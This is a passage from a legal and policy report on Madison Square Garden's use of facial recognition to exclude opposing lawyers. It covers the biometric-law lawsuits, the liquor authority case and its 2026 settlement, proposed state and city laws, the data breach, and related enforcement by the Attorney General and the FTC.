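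The judges expressly left the company's other arguments about the award undecided, so it remains unclear whether a venue can avoid Section 40-b by revoking tickets in bulk before anyone reaches the door. Frank's answer to that question was sensible, but the award based on it no longer stands.

### Gross and the meaning of "profit"

Two challenges to the ban remained in December 2023, ABA Journal reported. In one, a personal injury firm was seeking an injunction over the Mariah Carey concert, though the March ruling had made such an injunction much harder to get. The other was a proposed class action that Aaron Gross and Jacob Blumenkrantz had filed in federal court in March 2023. The two concertgoers wanted to represent everyone whose face the company had scanned at its New York City venues since 9 July 2021, according to ClassAction.org's *Madison Square Garden Owner Facing Class Action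 Over Alleged Use of Biometric Data*.

The city biometric law took effect on that date. Under the law, businesses that collect face scans or similar data must post a conspicuous sign at their entrances. They may not sell, lease or trade the data, share it for anything of value, or "otherwise profit from the transaction". According to Malone, the penalty is up to $500 for each negligent breach of the rule against sales and up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. At $500 each, a class of a million visitors could claim $500 million, which made this lawsuit far more dangerous than Rabij's.

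Nobody accused the company of selling faces in the ordinary sense, so the plaintiffs relied on the words "otherwise profit". In Pollock Cohen's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), they alleged that it was using biometric data "to benefit its bottom line". Their theory had four steps:

1. The company scans every visitor and shares the data with at least one outside vendor.
2. The vendor's software picks out the banned lawyers.
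3. The prospect of a ban discourages lawyers from suing.
4. Fewer lawsuits mean lower legal costs, and the saving is a profit.

The third step would have been the hardest to prove, but the plaintiffs did not have to prove it yet. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would break the law. Magistrate Judge James Cott, whose recommendations the district judge can reject, thought they would. On 9 January 2024 he recommended letting the biometric claim proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Madison Square Garden Facial ID Suit Should Advance, Judge Says* (2024). He recommended dismissing the plaintiffs' other claims.

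Judge Lewis Kaplan disagreed about the biometric claim in a five-page opinion dated 7 May 2024, and the court dismissed the case the next day. He first considered the word "transaction". Biometric Update's *MSGE wins dismissal of biometric data privacy law allegations* explains that the only possible transactions were the company's contract with its vendor and the transfer of data for matching. In both, the company was a customer paying for a service, and Kaplan wrote that calling a purchase a profit "defies common sense". Any saving on lawsuits came from the broader programme of excluding lawyers.

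Kaplan also thought the plaintiffs' reading would make the law contradict itself. The city lets businesses use biometric data commercially if they warn the public, and businesses pay for such systems because they expect some benefit. If every benefit counted as a profit, he reasoned, businesses could share the data only for applications "that are not useful", as quoted in MediaPost's *Madison Square Garden Defeats Suit Over Facial Recognition*. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the company's warning signs were missing or inadequate.

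Cardozo AELJ's *Understanding the Scope of NYC's Biometrics Law and its Implications for Businesses* defends Cott's view. It argues that Kaplan gave "otherwise profit" the same meaning as sharing data for something of value, which makes the phrase redundant. The objection is reasonable, but the phrase could still cover a broker who took a commission for arranging a sale of face data, since he would profit from the transaction without selling any data himself. Kaplan's point about useful applications is harder to answer.

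Kaplan wrote that, "as objectionable as" the company's use of the data "may be", it did not break the city law on the facts alleged. Under his reading, a company that posts a proper sign may pay a vendor to scan every visitor's face for its opponents in lawsuits. The case ended before the two sides exchanged evidence, so the court never determined whether the ban deterred any lawsuits or how much money it saved the company.

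The rule about signs has more force. In July 2024, a federal judge in Washington State followed Kaplan on profit in *Mallouk v. Amazon*, a case about a New York shop, but took the customers' complaint about missing signs more seriously. Amazon argued that the customers had consented to biometric collection. The judge answered that registering a palm print was not consent to other kinds of scanning, and that the law required a sign regardless. That October, a visitor to the New York Mets' baseball stadium sued over face scans there, alleging that the scans were undisclosed and generated a profit, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Plaintiffs' attorneys continue to test class action theories under New York City's Biometrics Law*.

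## What regulators and lawmakers did next, 2023 to December 2026

The State Liquor Authority went further against the attorney ban than any other part of New York's government. It began investigating in November 2022, after complaints about the ban, and filed charges on 13 February 2023, the deadline Rapiñan had set for the company's reply to the Attorney General. The case lasted more than three years, and the agency dropped the charges about the ban without ruling on them.

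### Alcohol and the duty to admit the public

The State Liquor Authority can take away a concert hall's liquor licence, though it cannot order the hall to let anyone in. Its rule 53.1(d) allows this when a venue stops operating as a "bona fide premises within the contemplation of the license". According to *Madison Square Garden v. The SLA*, a commentary from the law firm Whiteman Osterman & Hanna, the agency argued that licences of this kind are for places open to the public, and that the Garden, Radio City and the Beacon had ceased to be such places when they began turning away opposing lawyers. The agency distinguished this from bars refusing people over their age or clothes, because the company had barred the lawyers over their lawsuits, which had nothing to do with its responsibilities as a seller of alcohol.

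The company sued on 11 March to stop the case. *Madison Square Garden sues NY State Liquor Authority* (Ostadan, 2023) reports that nearly ten of the petition's 47 pages covered the agency's history of corruption, including bribes a chairman took from the Playboy Club in the 1960s. Dolan called the agency a "gangster-like governmental organization".

The petition's stronger arguments were that the words "open to the public" appear in neither the alcohol law nor the agency's rules, and that the ban kept out a small group of people only while their firms' lawsuits lasted. The first argument has some force, because a business should be able to tell from a rule what it forbids, and rule 53.1(d) leaves that to "the judgment of the Authority".

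The trial judge, Arthur Engoron, dismissed the suit on 30 March as premature. Becker's *Madison Square Garden v. The SLA* explains that the agency had not yet fined the company or revoked its licences, and that the agency's hearing might prevent the harm the company feared. Engoron also rejected the company's claim that only restaurants have to be open to the public. FOX 5 NY's *Judge throws out MSG's lawsuit against NY State Liquor Authority* reports that he quoted Dolan's television interview against him. The company had told the court that losing its licences would hurt it financially, but Dolan had told viewers that "we don't make all our money on alcohol". The company said it would go on enforcing the ban.

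### The fight over evidence

The agency had subpoenaed an outside party for documents eleven days before it filed the charges. The documents included sworn testimony that company officers had given in an unrelated Delaware case, according to Briseño (2023), in *MSG Must Provide Docs In Dispute With NY Liquor Agency*. In April, Engoron ordered the material brought to him so he could inspect it privately.

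The company meanwhile hired a private detective to follow Charles Stravalle, a part-time investigator for the agency. When Front Office Sports, a sports business news site, reported this, the company called it "a common and lawful practice." In May it asked a court to make Verizon hand over Stravalle's phone records. It alleged that the agency was "colluding" with politically influential lawyers, according to *Madison Square Garden accuses state liquor authority of colluding with lawyers* (Brachfeld, 2023). Banned lawyers had complained to the agency, but regulators routinely start investigations in response to complaints.

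The Appellate Division heard the company's appeal on 31 October. The company's lawyer, Randy Mastro, said the ban affected less than 0.8 percent of New York's lawyers and protected the integrity of litigation. Justice Ellen Gesmer replied that protecting it was the judges' job, and Justice Jeffrey Oing asked whether judges, police officers and firefighters would be banned next, Bloomberg Law reported. Anthony Raduazo, representing the agency for the Attorney General's office, argued that the company's venues "can exclude whomever they want" but can't do that and go on selling alcohol.

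On 28 November 2023, the judges in *Matter of Madison Sq. Garden Entertainment Corp. v New York State Liq. Auth.* (2023) upheld the dismissal and held that the agency had the authority to apply its public-access standard to theatres and arenas. New York's highest court had approved the same standard for a restaurant in 1970. The judges said the question of whether the agency was using that authority reasonably had to wait until after the agency's own hearing, and they saw no evidence that the officials who would decide the case had prejudged it.

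The judges ruled for the company on the documents, cancelling the subpoena because the agency had no power to issue one before a case was pending and had allowed four days for a reply when the law requires at least 20. A company spokesperson told Law.com that the company intended to appeal the rest of the decision, according to ABA Journal.

### The agreement of July 2026

The judges had also mentioned a second charge, about a change in the ownership of the venues' parent company. According to *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork* (Kost, 2026), the agency withdrew the access charges in July 2026, and the Garden, Radio City and the Beacon each agreed to pay $10,000, the maximum, for the unauthorised corporate change. The reported terms did not require the company to alter the attorney ban or its use of facial recognition.

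Jade Kraft, a spokesperson for the agency, said the withdrawal "should not be read as an endorsement" of any exclusion policy or facial recognition practice. She added that the agency could still review new complaints and was considering whether its rules should cover access to licensed premises. The company said only, and correctly, that the penalties were for an administrative error and not for its "biometric practices".

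Critics thought the agency had given in. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, by then Manhattan borough president, said he was "disappointed" that the agency had not interpreted its powers more aggressively (Rubinstein and Kilgannon, 2026, *Inquiry Into Dolan's Use of Facial Recognition Ends in Slap on Wrist*). He speculated that nobody wanted to cross an organisation whose team had just won the championship.

The complaint about the result is stronger. Becker had predicted in 2023 that the agency would probably not revoke the licences but might impose a fine and forbid entry policies unrelated to safety. The agency got a fine for something else and no limit on entry policies, even though an appeal court had confirmed its authority to bring the charges. It avoided the risk of losing on the merits. But Hoylman-Sigal wanted the agency to ban facial recognition, which the case could not have achieved. A duty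 to admit the public might have ended the attorney ban, but it would not have stopped the company from scanning everyone it admitted.

### The State Bar's repairs

The New York State Bar Association set up a working group on the dispute in February 2023. In its final report that November, NYSBA proposed three changes to the Civil Rights Law:

- Section 40-b would also cover "professional or collegiate sports venues".
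- Courts could issue injunctions against venues that break it.
- The penalty would rise tenfold, from between $100 and $500 to between $1,000 and $5,000.

Each change addresses a weakness that the Hutcher rulings had exposed. NYSBA's best argument for covering sport came from a 1940s case that had kept cinemas out of Section 40-b. The court reasoned that a person refused at one cinema can go to another, because a film plays at hundreds of them, whereas a play runs in very few places. That reasoning supports covering sport, because a Knicks home game takes place at only one venue.

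The injunction matters more than the money because a court order would be much harder to treat as a business expense. If the company turned away 100 lawyers and each won the new maximum, it would owe $500,000, which it might still consider affordable. However, the plan does not stop a venue from refusing to sell a lawyer a ticket.

NYSBA also argued that lawyers who help write such a policy may be breaking professional ethics rules, one of which forbids tactics with "no substantial purpose other than to embarrass or harm a third person". A violation of that rule would be difficult to prove when a memorandum lists other purposes, however weak.

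There is no sign that the legislature has adopted any of the three changes.

### Consent, and what it would not fix

NYSBA also backed a much broader bill, the Biometric Privacy Act (A.1362 in the Assembly and S.4457 in the Senate). Before collecting people's face scans, fingerprints or similar data, a business would have to tell them so in writing, say why, and obtain a written release. It would also have to publish a policy for destroying the data once it had served its purpose or after three years, whichever came first. People could sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional one, or for their actual losses if greater, plus lawyers' fees.

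An arena that scans everyone would find the bill hard to comply with, because it would need a release from all 20,000 people in the building, including those whose friends had bought the tickets. Plaintiffs would also not need to make the argument about "profit" on which the federal lawsuit against the company failed, because scanning without consent would itself be the violation.

NYSBA's claim that the consent rule would prevent abuses like the Garden's seems too optimistic, because nothing in its account of the bill stops a venue from making the release a condition of entry. Most fans would probably sign, just as they accept the other small print on a ticket, and a lawyer on the watchlist would have to refuse the scan or be caught by it.

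The legislature did not pass the bill before its two-year session ended in 2024, so it lapsed. *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, the website of the Ban the Scan coalition of civil rights groups, lists four newer state bills that would ban facial recognition by police, landlords, schools and public accommodations. Those bills will also lapse unless they pass before the current session ends at the end of 2026.

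### The stolen files

In June 2026, hackers published 45 gigabytes of data stolen from the company. Cox downloaded the data and found a document called "Facial Recognition Activists.docx" (*Madison Square Garden Made Dossier on Activists Who Opposed Facial Recognition*, 2026). The document profiles three people: Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, and Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. It lists each person's background, contact details where available, social media accounts with follower counts, and remarks about the Garden's cameras. It also includes screenshots of Greer's tweets, one asking who on the City Council might introduce a ban.

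The document is dated 23 December 2022, the day after Senator Krueger wrote to the State Liquor Authority. It was on a shared company system, so other employees could probably read it. Nobody has established who wrote it. The company did not respond to Cox.

Press offices often collect critics' public statements, and the document alone is not evidence that the company put the three on a watchlist or turned them away. It is still uncomfortable for a company that describes its facial recognition as a security measure, because the three had only talked to journalists and posted online.

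On 16 June Carlos Avalos, who had been to a concert at the Garden in September 2025, filed a proposed class action in federal court. *MSG Data Breach Lawsuit Could Test Liability for Sports Venues* (Romano, 2026) summarises the complaint. Avalos alleges that a group called ShinyHunters published visitors' data after the company did not pay a ransom. He alleges that the data covered up to 26 million people and included facial recognition records, credit scores and Social Security numbers, and says he believes his own information was in it. No court has tested these allegations.

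A leaked face template is a more lasting problem than a leaked password because people cannot change their faces. But a federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own. Romano thinks this was the main obstacle. The Supreme Court has held that a speculative risk of future harm is not enough, so Avalos would need to show more than a possibility that thieves will someday misuse his data.

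Four more lawsuits followed. The plaintiffs in four of the five dropped their cases without giving reasons in court, according to Front Office Sports' *MSG Dodges Data-Breach Suits But Lawyer Warns Privacy Fight Isn't Over* (2026). The company said the suits rested on "unsupported speculation and false assumptions". The plaintiffs can refile, and the lawyer for Avalos, one of the four, said the dispute was only beginning. The judge in the fifth case scheduled a first conference for 22 October, and its outcome is unknown.

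An earlier security incident is easier to confirm. In a notice dated 23 February, Madison Square Garden (2026) told recipients that the incident had involved their names and Social Security numbers, and offered them two years of credit monitoring.

In July the company also sued the magazine Wired for defamation over an article alleging that the company kept a list of LGBTQIA celebrities who came to events. Wired called the claims "baseless and ridiculous", according to Law360's *MSG Claims Wired Lied In Article About Celebrity 'Risk' List*.

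### The city's proposed ban

Campaigners cited the theft in support of a City Council bill. The bill would bar arenas, concert venues, shops and other businesses open to the public from using faces, irises, voices, fingerprints or gait to identify or verify customers, even with their consent. Customers could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless breach.

Lane (2026) reported in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* that by 14 August 2026 the bill had 28 sponsors among the council's 51 members and the support of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration. It still needed the backing of the Speaker, Julie Menin, who had not endorsed it. Kim (2026) reported in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* that on 12 November the Council passed a different privacy bill, Menin's ban on using shoppers' personal data to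 set prices. Cahn's group, S.T.O.P., welcomed that vote and renewed its call for the ban on face scans. As of early December, there was no sign that the Council had passed the face-scan ban.

Suppose that each proposal had become law, and that an opposing lawyer arrived at the Garden with a valid Knicks ticket.

| Proposal | Could the company turn her away? | Could it scan her face? |
|---|---|---|
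| State Bar's changes to Section 40-b | No | Yes |
| Biometric Privacy Act | Yes | Only with her written release |
| City ban | Yes, if guards identified her some other way | No |

Businesses have a reasonable case against the city's approach. An arena may know who assaulted an usher last season, and guards checking photographs will miss him more often than a camera will. The supermarket chain Wegmans has defended scanning shoppers in its New York City stores by citing the elevated risk there. Even NYSBA counted security among the legitimate uses of the technology. The Garden's own defence was weaker. A spokesperson told Lane that people have always recognised one another's faces and that this now happens electronically, but no guard could memorise the faces of thousands of lawyers.

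A narrower law could permit watchlists of people with a record of violence and forbid every other kind, which is roughly what the lawmakers asked of Dolan in January 2023. Such a law would be hard to enforce because outsiders can't see who is on a watchlist. The public only learned that Madison Square Garden's list included lawyers because guards began stopping them. An outright ban is easier to check, but it would also prohibit the security uses that most people would accept.

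### The Attorney General after the letter

Letitia James's office stayed involved in the dispute by defending the State Liquor Authority in the company's lawsuit, as it commonly does for state agencies. In January 2023 Rapiñan had warned the company that excluding lawyers might be illegal, but in October Raduazo, arguing for the Authority, told the appeal judges that the company could exclude whomever it liked if it gave up alcohol. Although that argument concerned liquor law, the same court had held seven months earlier that Section 40-b requires the company to admit ticket holders to concerts.

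There is no public sign that the office took further action of its own against the company. In November 2026, however, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, which has more of the expertise that such an inquiry needs. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists the unit's subjects as consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety. From 1 January 2027, the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. The law will not apply to the Garden, because an arena that buys face-matching software is not such a developer.

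The unit belongs to the Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). The 2023 letter came from the Civil Rights Bureau, in the Division of Social Justice, but the new unit is also supposed to give technical help to investigations elsewhere in the office. In a case like the Garden's, its staff could examine the software's error rates for different groups of visitors. In 2023, Rapiñan had to cite general research and ask the company what it was doing about bias.

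### Rite Aid and a binding order

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition to look for shoplifters. The software had repeatedly misidentified Black women, as Lane notes. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. James had asked for an explanation in her letter, whereas the FTC's order exposed Rite Aid to penalties if it kept using the technology.

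The FTC had more favourable facts in the Rite Aid case, because false matches had harmed customers, whereas the software at Radio City had identified Conlon correctly. The case is therefore a poor model for challenging the attorney ban, but it would be a useful one for the bias concern at the end of Rapiñan's letter if investigators found that the Garden's cameras made similar mistakes.

The FTC also had a broader law, which lets it act against "unfair" business practices, meaning those that cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. New York's general consumer law covered only deceptive practices in 2023, and the company had been fairly open about its ban. The state has since passed the FAIR Business Practices Act, which lets the Attorney General, but not private plaintiffs, sue over unfair or abusive conduct, according to Orrick's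 *State Attorney General Update* (2026). James could now argue that scanning millions of people to find a few thousand lawyers is unfair, whether or not Section 40-b covers basketball. The company would reply that the scans also protect the crowd, and a court would have to weigh that protection against the harm.
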